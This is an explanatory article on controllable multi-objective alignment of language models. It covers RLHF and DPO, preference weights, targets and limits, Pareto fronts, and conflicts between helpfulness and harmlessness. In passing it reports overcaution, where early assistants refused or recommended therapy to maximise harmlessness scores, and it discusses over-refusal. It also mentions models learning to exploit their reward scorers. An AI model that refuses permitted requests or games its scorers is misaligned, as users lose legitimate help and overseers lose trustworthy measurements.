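# Controllable multi-objective alignment: setting helpfulness, harmlessness and other goals when a language model is used

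## What it means to set preferences when a model is used

Controllable multi-objective alignment is a family of methods for training or combining language models so that the balance between goals (objectives), such as helpfulness and harmlessness, can be adjusted after training. The user, or the company running the model, sends a preference control with the question. This is an explicit setting for how much of each objective the reply should have. Ordinary alignment training, in which developers fit a model's behaviour to human preferences, provides no such setting.

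*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how one adjustable model replies to the question "Which superpower would you not want?" under different settings of two weights, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, that sum to 1. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists some common superpowers (flying, super strength, telepathy, running fast) and wishes the user a fun day. With the weight split evenly, it asks which superhero the user would rather be. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replies that it would not want the power to run fast. The replies differ, but a reader who did not know the settings would struggle to put them in order. The only reply that answers the question comes from the setting with no weight on helpfulness. Explaining how that can happen requires knowing what the training optimises and who or what does the scoring.

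### How ordinary training fixes one balance

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, break into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then give it prompts, sample two answers to each, and ask people which answer is better. From these comparisons they train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores:

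$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

In the last phase the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (typically proximal policy optimisation, PPO) shifts the language model towards higher scores:

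$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Without that penalty, training would push the model toward answers unlike any the reward model learned from, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

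Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the best possible $\pi$ for the objective above gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the comparisons:

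$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the person chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons in the dataset. Each ratio divides an answer's current probability by its probability under the starting model. The loss falls when the chosen answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops to about 0.626. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the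 method is much simpler to implement than RLHF and more stable to train.

RLHF and DPO treat the balance between goals in much the same way, because both learn from judgements that one answer is better than another. A labeller who picks a guarded answer over a fuller one has already decided how much helpfulness to give up for caution, and the judgement doesn't record the two considerations separately. The parameter $\beta$ doesn't make this balance adjustable later, since it controls distance from the starting model and developers set it before training.

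Collecting separate rankings does not help by itself either. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gathered separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness at the AI company Anthropic. They then trained a single reward model on the mixture and used its score as the reward. The proportions of the mixture helped set the balance between the two goals, although larger reward models were much less sensitive to them.

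Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, call such methods unidirectional: they push the model towards one scalar reward, and the user has nothing left to set. He and colleagues make the same complaint about RLHF, that it commits to a single average preference of the developer's choosing. Guo and colleagues also argue that unidirectional training produces poor trade-offs, because gains on one objective come with losses on another, a cost they call the alignment tax. (Bai and colleagues use that phrase for something else, the loss of general ability that small models suffer after RLHF.)

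### What the three objectives mean, and what experiments score

The usual objectives take their names from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that an aligned assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear, concise attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest one gives accurate information, is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not misrepresent its abilities. A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination, politely refuses to assist with dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice.

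The definitions overlap. Askell and colleagues want the assistant to attempt the task "as long as this isn't harmful", which builds part of harmlessness into helpfulness. They also call all three criteria at least somewhat subjective, note that what counts as harm varies between people and cultures, and hold whoever deploys the system responsible for the definition.

Experiments use a particular scorer to put a number on each goal. Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. For helpfulness, workers chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, so the score also covered honesty. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply; the other reply became the "harmless" example. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled about 4,200 of these "harmless"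 examples. They judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused on safety grounds or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to perform, for instance by printing nonsense or repeating the query. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been preferred because the other reply was worse. A reward model trained on such data could learn to score broken replies as harmless.

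Later work on adjustable models has the same problem in different forms. He and colleagues score helpfulness and harmlessness with two small reward models built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and use those scores in place of human ratings. That probably partly explains the superpower replies, since a higher setting is meant to produce more of whatever the scorer rewards, which on an innocuous question can have little to do with what a reader would call harmless. Guo and colleagues use GPT-4, a much stronger model from OpenAI, as the judge, with a written rubric for each objective. Their harmlessness rubric counts false and misleading information as harm, so it overlaps with honesty. A harmlessness of 5 in one experiment and a harmlessness weight of 0.5 in another are therefore different quantities on different scales, and anyone comparing two controls should look up the scorers first.

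### Trade-offs on a small example

Suppose a developer has an adjustable model and two scorers, each with a scale from 0 to 10. The developer runs the model on the same prompts at five settings of the helpfulness weight and averages the scores. The figures are invented.

| Weight on helpfulness | Outcome | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 2 | 9 |
| 0.25 | B | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | C | 3 | 4 |
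| 0.75 | D | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | E | 8 | 4 |

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates C, scoring 4 against 3 on helpfulness and 8 against 4 on harmlessness, so C is a worse result than B whatever the user's priorities. Nothing in the table dominates A, B, D or E, and these four make up the **Pareto front** of the set. Moving from any of them to a higher score on one objective means accepting a lower score on the other.

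The most common way to choose among such outcomes is a **weighted sum**, a form of scalarisation (turning several scores into one number). With a weight $w$ on helpfulness, the total is $w \times \text{helpfulness} + (1-w) \times \text{harmlessness}$. A has the highest total when $w$ is below one third, B when it is between one third and one half, and E when it is above one half. D is on the front, and a user who wants a middling amount of both might well choose it, but no weight selects it because it lies below the straight line joining B and E. D comes closest at $w = 0.5$, where it totals 5 while B and E both total 6. The outcome also changes abruptly as $w$ passes one half, from helpfulness 4 and harmlessness 8 to helpfulness 8 and harmlessness 4, and raising $w$ from 0.6 to 0.9 then changes nothing.

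He and colleagues observed a related effect in a toy game where an agent spends each step either fishing or gathering wood. Both activities succeed half the time, so a 200-step episode yields about 100 items however the agent divides its time, and the front is a straight line. With any unequal weighting, the weighted sum is therefore highest at an end point of the line, where the agent does only one activity. Agents trained on weighted sums, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, accordingly tended to collect one good at the expense of the other.

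**Hypervolume** measures how good the whole set of outcomes is. With two objectives, it is the area of the region of score pairs that at least one outcome matches or beats, counted from a fixed reference point. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the area is the sum of four vertical strips along the helpfulness axis. From 0 to 2, the best harmlessness score is A's 9, which gives an area of 2 × 9 = 18. From 2 to 4 it is B's 8, adding 16. From 4 to 5 it is D's 5, adding 5, and from 5 to 8 it is E's 4, adding 12, for a total of 51. C adds nothing because it lies inside the region that B already covers. Moving the reference point to (1, 1) cuts the total to 35 with no change in the model, so two hypervolumes are comparable only when they use the same reference point and scorers.

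A large hypervolume also leaves open whether the control works. If someone shuffled the first column of the table, the hypervolume would still be 51 and the setting would be useless. Researchers therefore add a rank correlation, usually **Kendall's tau**, which compares the order of the settings with the order of the results. Take every pair of rows and ask whether the row with the higher helpfulness weight also has the higher helpfulness score. Five rows make ten pairs. Nine agree and one does not, since helpfulness falls from 4 to 3 between B and C. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the number of pairs:

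$$\tau = \frac{9-1}{10} = 0.8$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means a complete reversal. The size of each step doesn't affect the value, so a model whose helpfulness rose only from 5.0 to 5.1 across the five settings could still score 1.

Tau also depends on what researchers rank. For two objectives, He and colleagues rank outcomes by their angle from a reference point, in effect by the ratio of one score to the other. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the ratios of harmlessness to helpfulness in the table are 4.5, 2, 1.33, 1 and 0.5. The ratio falls at every step, so tau by this method is a perfect 1. Yet a user who moved the weight from 0.25 to 0.5 to get more help got less of both helpfulness and harmlessness.

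### From control codes to adjustable assistants

Putting a setting into the model's input is older than today's chat assistants. In *CTRL* (2019), Keskar and colleagues trained a model on text with a control code in front of every passage, so that it learned to predict each next word from both the code and the preceding words. The model had 1.6 billion parameters and around 50 codes, according to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which used it as a baseline. To get positive or negative text from it, that paper's researchers entered the code for reviews followed by a high or low rating, which is close to asking for a target score.

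Methods for balancing competing goals came from multi-objective optimisation and reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a separate reward for each goal. According to He and colleagues, some of this work used weighted sums, while a method Désidéri published in 2009 looks for an update that improves every objective at once, if one exists. Other algorithms trace the entire Pareto front, which He and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for models with billions of parameters.

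Versions for language models followed in 2023 and 2024. Rewarded Soups trains one model per reward and averages their parameters in the proportions the user wants. MODPO, which extends DPO to several objectives, trains a separate model for each balance between them. Rewards-in-Context writes the desired reward values into the prompt, and Guo and colleagues' controllable preference optimisation similarly uses a score for each objective. Shi and colleagues' method leaves the trained models unchanged and combines the objectives during decoding, the word-by-word production of a reply.

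Whichever of these a developer favours, the first step is to measure how far the objectives conflict, using the developer's own prompts and the scorers that will later judge the result. If two objectives rise together, one fixed model may serve everyone. The developer can then choose what the user will set (a target score, a weight, or a limit below which an objective may not fall), which narrows down how to build the control. The next step is to test the control, first with benchmark scores and then with people trying to get what they want. Finally, the developer decides who may use each setting and, most importantly, who may turn harmlessness down.

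## Measuring how far the objectives conflict

To check whether there is a trade-off to control, a developer trains a handful of models from the same starting model: one on each objective alone, one on the mixed data, and several with fixed weights such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The developer then scores every model on every objective, using the same prompts, and plots one score against the other. Some objectives barely interact, like the nearly independent reward models in a summarisation task described later.

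Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran most of the experiments in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They scored its responses with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and averaged each score over about 8,200 test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels the two qualities separately.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Replies judged harmless |
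|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF (helpfulness, with a limit on harm) | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| Gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO) | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

Training for one objective alone lowers the score on the other far below the starting model's, so there is a trade-off. But GAPO, which trains for both, scores well above the starting model on both, so most of the drop in the single-objective runs was avoidable.

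Single-objective runs may not reach the best possible score on each axis. On prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, the model trained only for helpfulness scored 9.44 for helpfulness, while GAPO scored 12.56.

The choice of scorer also affects the measurement. Li and colleagues graded their models with the same reward models used to train them, which favours any model that has learned to exploit those scorers. They also had GPT-4o compare replies on separate prompts, and GAPO still did well. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) avoids AI judges and learned preference models because their errors would add noise. It uses fixed rules for every objective except harmlessness, which a toxicity classifier scores. It also stops rewarding length beyond 150 words, citing 2024 work in which a reward for length alone recovered most of the gain from RLHF. Without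 such a cap, a developer could mistake a conflict between long and short replies for one between helpfulness and another objective.

One training run per setting may not be enough to measure a conflict between objectives. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports large differences in convergence between runs with identical settings under one of its training algorithms. It gives results for the fastest of three runs of each method. This is defensible for comparing methods, but measuring a conflict requires all three, because the spread between them may be as large as the trade-off.

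A downward slope in the plot has three possible causes, which the plot alone can't separate. In a **real conflict**, no reply to the request is both complete and safe. In a **data conflict**, the preference pairs for one objective favour replies that are worse on another. In an **optimisation conflict**, the training updates for one objective undo progress on another, although different updates would have improved both. Telling these causes apart requires changing one thing at a time.

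| Cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | Collect many replies to the same request, some written by people, and score each on both objectives | No reply scores well on both |
| Data conflict | Score both replies in every pair on every objective, then retrain without the pairs that disagree | The loss shrinks, with the training method unchanged |
| Optimisation conflict | Keep the data and change how training combines the updates | Both scores rise |

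More than one cause can be present at once.

### Conflict in the requests

Helpfulness and harmlessness clearly conflict when a user asks for help planning a bank robbery, because a more complete answer is more harmful. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that reward models they trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance at picking the better reply on the other. A reward model trained on both was able to learn to favour help on ordinary requests and polite refusal on harmful ones, because the two behaviours mostly apply to different requests.

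Larger reward models were better at judging helpfulness and harmlessness together. Only small language models lost general ability after RLHF, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on standard tests. Bai and colleagues warned that extrapolating from small models could be misleading. This warning applies to the newer experiments in this section, most of which use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

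Even so, their early assistants became overcautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues explain that a model can get a very good harmlessness score by replying "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being helpful. Harmlessness had reached the top of the range in the training data, while helpfulness could still improve. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed the overcaution. The labels had also contributed, because crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply and the data therefore never showed what a good response to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that explains why the request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. Such a reply is more useful than a bare refusal and no more dangerous, so some of the apparent conflict is avoidable even on harmful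 requests.

Declining a request that is safe to answer is usually called over-refusal. To measure it, a developer collects safe requests that resemble dangerous ones ("How do I kill a Python process?") and counts how many the model refuses. A test of only harmful requests can't detect over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

Two recent experiments give indirect evidence of over-refusal. Li and colleagues' harmlessness-only model refused most prompts, and its helpfulness score on 6,240 HH-RLHF helpfulness prompts fell from 5.75 to −2.53. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, trained a version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, on safety data alone. Its harmless rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 46.73% to 90.38%. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions,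 its win rate against the starting model was 35.90%, where 50% would mean no change. Over-refusal could explain the loss of helpfulness in both experiments, but so could vaguer answers, and neither experiment counted refusals of borderline safe requests. Both also tested research models trained towards one goal, so they don't give an over-refusal rate for any commercial assistant of 2025 or 2026.

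### The safety–helpfulness ceiling

Huang and colleagues explain the trade-off differently, arguing that the training prompts limit what any reply can score. They took harmful prompts from one dataset and ordinary prompts from another, and had the model write 16, 32 or 64 replies to each. An AI judge scored helpfulness from 1 to 5, and a classifier marked each reply safe or unsafe.

On the ordinary prompts, the share of replies scoring 4 or 5 changed by less than 2% as the number of samples grew. On the harmful prompts, more than 30% of replies got the lowest helpfulness score, and extra sampling did not raise the highest scores. Training on pairs drawn from these replies was similarly limited. When the model was trained on both objectives together, its harmless rate was above 99%, but its helpfulness win rate stayed between 53% and 55% regardless of the number of samples.

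Their remedy, MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation), rewrites the prompts:

1. Find prompts on which the model's replies score poorly on one objective, usually helpfulness.
2. Have a language model merge each one with a prompt that calls for the missing quality, in several versions. (An invented example would be a question about breaking into a house merged with one about choosing better locks.)
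3. Sample replies to each version, and keep the versions that produce both safe and unsafe replies.
4. Choose the version with the largest gap between the most helpful safe reply and the least helpful unsafe one.
5. Train with DPO, using the first of those replies as the chosen answer and the second as the rejected one.

Huang and colleagues replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 such examples. In training for both objectives at once, the model reached a harmless rate of 96.54% and a helpfulness win rate of 79.13%. Plain DPO got 56.15% and 71.05%, and the strongest rival on safety, a multi-objective variant of DPO called MO-ODPO, got 95.00% and 69.06%. (The paper gives MORA's average as 86.67%, but its two rates average 87.84%.)

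These large gains are good evidence that pure safety prompts are poor training material for helpfulness. They are weaker evidence that the conflict comes from the prompt itself, because the training schedule also matters. With 16 samples per prompt, training on the objectives one after the other gave a helpfulness win rate of 39.56%, while training on them together gave 54.41% at almost the same harmless rate. Sampling from one model also shows only what that model tends to write, and a person might write a better reply.

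The tests contain little conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because they measure harmlessness on AdvBench and helpfulness on AlpacaEval. A model could do very well on both by refusing every harmful request and answering every ordinary one well. MORA brings a model closer to doing this. Users still send the original harmful requests unmerged, and any conflict in those requests remains.

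### Conflict in the preference data

Data conflict is easier to measure, because a developer can look for it before training. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, call a pair reward-consistent if the chosen reply beats the rejected one on every objective:

$$r_j(x,y_w) > r_j(x,y_l) \quad \text{for every objective } j$$

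In HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset, 60% of pairs fail this test for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The DPO loss explains why such pairs do harm. For a single pair, DPO moves the parameters by a positive multiple of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. If another objective ranks the two replies the other way round, its update points in the opposite direction. Xu and colleagues prove a related result for two multi-objective extensions of DPO: the extra gradient from a second objective does not oppose the first if and only if the pair is reward-consistent.

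To test this, they took a model already trained for harmlessness and trained it for helpfulness on different parts of UltraFeedback, another preference dataset.

| Helpfulness training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| All pairs | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.12% | 74.12% |
| Consistent pairs only | 90.96% | 43.35% |

The smaller number of consistent pairs probably doesn't explain why they did less damage, because the inconsistent pairs were also only part of the dataset and did more damage than the whole of it. This suggests that the disagreement within the pairs was responsible. Filtering out the inconsistent pairs also left only about a fifth of the helpfulness gain, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the smaller amount of data.

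The method therefore generates new pairs. For each prompt, the model writes eight more replies, reward models score all the candidates, and the method keeps a consistent pair with a large gap in scores. On UltraFeedback, this gave a harmless rate of 84.42% and a win rate of 71.13%, which preserved almost all of the helpfulness gain while reducing harmlessness far less.

The result still depends on what the scorers reward. In Xu and colleagues' example, a software developer asks how to get the most out of a GPT model. The new chosen reply adds advice to respect ethical guidelines and avoid generating harmful content. This counts as an improvement in harmlessness, though the developer may see it as padding.

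### Conflict in the updates

Even when every pair is consistent, updates for different objectives can interfere because they change the same parameters. Write $J_1$ for the helpfulness score and $J_2$ for harmlessness. A small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of $J_1$ changes $J_2$ by approximately

$$\Delta J_2 \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla J_1, \nabla J_2 \rangle$$

If the inner product is negative, training for helpfulness lowers harmlessness. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts any non-zero inner product as a conflict. This definition is too broad, because a positive inner product means that the objectives help each other.

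When the gradients of two objectives conflict, a training method can make one objective worse unnecessarily. In a model with two parameters, let the gradient be (3, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness, with an inner product of −3. Adding the two gives a step in the direction (2, 1), which raises helpfulness at a rate of 6 but lowers harmlessness at a rate of 1, because the helpfulness gradient is longer. If training first scales both gradients to length 1, their sum is about (0.29, 0.71), and that step raises helpfulness at a rate of 0.88 and harmlessness at a rate of 0.41.

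GAPO adds this kind of rescaling to Désidéri's method, which looks for an update that improves every objective but on its own lets the objective with the smallest gradient dominate. For two objectives, the standard version of GAPO amounts to scaling the gradients to equal length and averaging them. To save memory, Li and colleagues compute the gradients only for the model's last layer, so their guarantee of improvement on every objective does not strictly apply to the full model.

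After a model is trained for harmlessness, OrthAlign breaks the change in each weight matrix into separate directions, ranked by how much they contributed to the change. To protect what the model has learned, it then restricts helpfulness training to directions that contributed little. Allowing more directions gives helpfulness more room to improve but puts harmlessness at risk, so the method picks the largest number that keeps a harmlessness score within a set tolerance. In one test, increasing the number from 12 to 26 cut the harmless rate from 93.80% to 81.34%. The mathematical guarantee covers small steps and assumes that everything harmlessness depends on lies within the protected directions.

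Lin and colleagues report the same figures for plain DPO on SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2 as Xu and colleagues do, so the two remedies can be roughly compared.

| Training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.24% | 60.24% |
| DPO on reward-consistent data | 84.15% | 62.85% |
| DPO with OrthAlign's restricted updates | 93.84% | 65.71% |

Changing either the data or the updates improved both scores, so both kinds of conflict were limiting plain DPO. OrthAlign's gain was larger, but that doesn't prove the updates were the bigger problem, because restricting them may also limit the damage from inconsistent pairs.

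A negative inner product between two objectives' gradients is weak evidence of conflict by itself, because bad labels can also produce one. A developer can recompute it using only reward-consistent pairs, and if it stays negative, bad labels are not the whole explanation. Opposed gradients are also expected at the end of training if the model has reached the Pareto front, because once no small step can improve both objectives, two non-zero gradients must point in exactly opposite directions.

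The way a method combines rewards can cause problems before any gradients are combined. A reply scoring 1 for correctness and 0 for safety has the same average as one scoring 0.5 on each, so training on the average does not favour the second. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) penalises uneven scores instead. Its 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.254 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, against 0.207 for a rival method, averaged over five training runs. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes the alignment tax to single rewards that favour whichever objective is easiest to optimise. Bai and colleagues' overcautious assistants fit that description well.

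### Whether fixed training is suboptimal

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, DPO on mixed data lowered helpfulness from 6.53 to 5.99, which fits their criticism of unidirectional training. But two quite different problems could cause such a drop.

The fixed model may lie inside the Pareto front, dominated by another model built from the same start. Plain DPO is dominated in the comparison above, and so is Safe RLHF in Li and colleagues' results, where GAPO beats it on both scores. This is a training failure that better data or better updates corrected without adding a user setting, since the models that did better were also fixed.

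Or the model may lie on the front, at a point that some users dislike. Li and colleagues' standard version of GAPO scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, while a second version with stronger rescaling scored 7.67 and 6.81. If those differences are real, neither version will suit both a user who wants more help and one who wants more caution, which is a problem that a control can solve.

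A control can also work as intended and still offer only poor options. Li and colleagues tested Rewarded Soups on their helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models. They compared it with two methods that train a separate model for each weighting: ordinary weighted rewards, and a version of GAPO that weights the rescaled gradients. Both produced fronts that completely dominated the one from Rewarded Soups. Weighted GAPO did better than ordinary weighted rewards in most cases at the balanced weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Plotting only an adjustable model's settings would hide the gap between it and separately trained models, so the best fixed models belong on the same plot.

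## Choosing what the user sets: a target score, a weight or a limit

If users want different points on the front, the developer has to decide what those users can set. In the formulas below, $s_i(y)$ is the score of response $y$ on objective $i$.

A **target score** names a level $c_i$ for each objective, and the model looks for the response that comes closest:

$$\min_y \sum_i |s_i(y) - c_i|$$

With **preference weights** $w_i$, the model looks for the highest weighted sum:

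$$\max_y \sum_i w_i\, s_i(y), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

A **limit** sets a floor $b$ under one objective, and the model does as well as it can on another:

$$\max_y\; s_1(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_2(y) \ge b$$

Setting a target score is meant to produce a response with a particular level of each quality. If the user sets weights instead, and all of them are above zero, no available response should beat the chosen one on every objective. A limit should keep one quality above a minimum, however much the other falls.

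### One request, three controls

Suppose a model can give three responses to a request, which score as follows from 0 to 10.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 9 |

With a weight $w$ on helpfulness, A totals $2 + 7w$, C totals $9 - 7w$, and B always totals 5. C has the highest total when $w$ is below one half, and A has the highest when $w$ is above it. No weight selects B, because even at exactly one half, A and C both total 5.5.

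A target of (5, 5) selects B, which matches it exactly, while A and C each miss by a total of 7 points. A minimum harmlessness score of 5 also selects B, because A scores below that and B is more helpful than C.

A target and a floor would lead to different choices if the model could also give a response scoring (7, 5). With a floor, the model would choose this response because it is more helpful than B and just as harmless, but with a target it would still choose B. A user who sets a target below the best available score is requesting a deliberately weaker answer. That makes sense for length or reading level, where a higher score isn't better. It makes much less sense for honesty, since a user who sets a target of 3 out of 10 is asking to be misled.

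A target can also be out of reach. No response here scores (9, 9), and for some requests, such as help with a bank robbery, no response could. The model then has to choose the response closest to the target, and which one is closest depends on the formula. Adding up the misses gives 7 for A and C and 8 for B, so A and C are closer. Squaring the misses before adding them gives 49 for A and C and 32 for B, so B is closest. The user sets the same target either way and probably doesn't know which formula the developer chose. A floor can be unreachable too (10 for harmlessness would rule out all three responses), so a system with limits needs a fallback, such as a refusal.

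Many users will set a target for one objective and leave the rest alone. In Guo and colleagues' version, the model maximises every objective that has no target, so those objectives have to be weighted against the target. Suppose the user sets a helpfulness target of 5, and harmlessness is maximised with equal weight. B gets 0 for meeting the target exactly, plus 5 for harmlessness, a total of 5. C gets −3 for missing the target by 3, plus 9 for harmlessness, a total of 6. C is chosen, even though its helpfulness is only 2 and B's is what the user asked for. Guo and colleagues' trained model also changed a quality that the user had not set. It scored 4.09 out of 10 for helpfulness when given only the top harmlessness target, against 7.11 when given only the top helpfulness target.

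### Whether weighted sums miss part of the front

The standard objection to weights is that no choice of them selects an outcome in a dent in the front, such as response B, or outcome D in the earlier example. Das and Dennis (1997) explained this geometrically in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line across the plot towards better scores. The last outcome the line touches has the highest weighted sum, and an outcome in a dent is never the last. They also explained why evenly spaced weights often produce unevenly spaced outcomes, even on a front with no dents.

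If a model can vary its answers, however, it can give A half the time and C half the time. Its average scores are then (5.5, 5.5), which is better than B on both objectives. Other proportions give every other point on the straight line between A and C, and B lies below that line. B is therefore not on the Pareto front of average scores, and the weighted sum correctly skips it.

This holds well beyond three responses. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a stochastic policy chooses partly by chance. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) credit Lu and colleagues (2022) with proving that the average scores achievable by stochastic policies form a convex set. Such a set has no dents, because it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Every point on the front therefore maximizes some weighted sum of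 the scores. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues also show that the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. With deterministic policies, which always do the same thing in the same situation, weighted sums can miss some points on the front.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that the corners are deterministic policies and that a user never needs to mix more policies than there are objectives. The second result holds for any scoring rule, however curved, that gives a higher score whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same. For two objectives, two policies are enough, as with A and C.

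Language models normally sample their words, so they are stochastic. Even a model with no randomness can answer some prompts in the style of A and others in the style of C, which gives about the same benchmark average as choosing between the two styles at random. The proofs assume that the policy can be any rule, but a neural network may not learn every mixture from a finite amount of training, so the front a developer measures can still curve inward in places.

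Weighted sums therefore miss parts of the front for single responses, as is commonly claimed, but the claim is mostly wrong for averages. A user who wants a balanced response gets one that scores 9 on one goal and 2 on the other, while the benchmark reports 5.5 for both. Targets have the same problem if training applies them to averages. He and colleagues, who use the weights as reward targets, measure how far the average reward is from the target, so an even mix of A and C would meet a target of (5.5, 5.5) exactly. The remedy is to plot the scores of individual responses alongside the averages.

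Weights have another weakness that convexity doesn't fix. At $w = 0.5$, every mixture of A and C, including either one alone, totals 5.5, so the weight doesn't determine which to use. Any other weight selects A or C alone, as with the agent in the fishing game. Qiu and colleagues prefer **Tchebycheff scalarisation**, which multiplies each objective's shortfall from its best achievable score by its weight, then minimises the largest result. Here the best achievable score is 9 on each objective. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 3.5 for A and C but 2 for B, so this rule selects B. If mixtures are allowed, it selects the even mixture of A and C, whose largest weighted shortfall is 1.75.

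In practice, the penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the jump from one end to the other less abrupt. The formula behind DPO, with the weighted total as the reward, shows by how much. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equally often and $\beta = 1$. At $w = 0.5$, the trained model still gives B about 23% of the time. Raising $w$ to 0.6 increases the share of A from 38% to 65%. A smaller $\beta$ would make the change more abrupt.

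### What the numbers are measured in

The effect of a weight depends on the scales of the scores. Suppose the developer replaces the helpfulness scorer with one that runs from 0 to 100, so that A scores 90 and C scores 20. At equal weights, A now totals 46 and C totals 14.5. The helpfulness weight at which they tie drops from 0.5 to about 0.09, so a user who leaves the slider in the middle always gets A. Reward models differ in scale by about this much because their training doesn't require them to use the same range.

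In 1998, Das and Dennis proved that normal-boundary intersection, another method of tracing the front, does not depend on the relative scales of the objectives. It also turns evenly spaced settings into evenly spaced outcomes, unlike weighted sums. A developer who wants to keep weights can correct for differences in scale by rescaling the scorers to the same average and spread on a fixed set of replies. The weights then depend on that set, so anyone reporting them should say what was in it.

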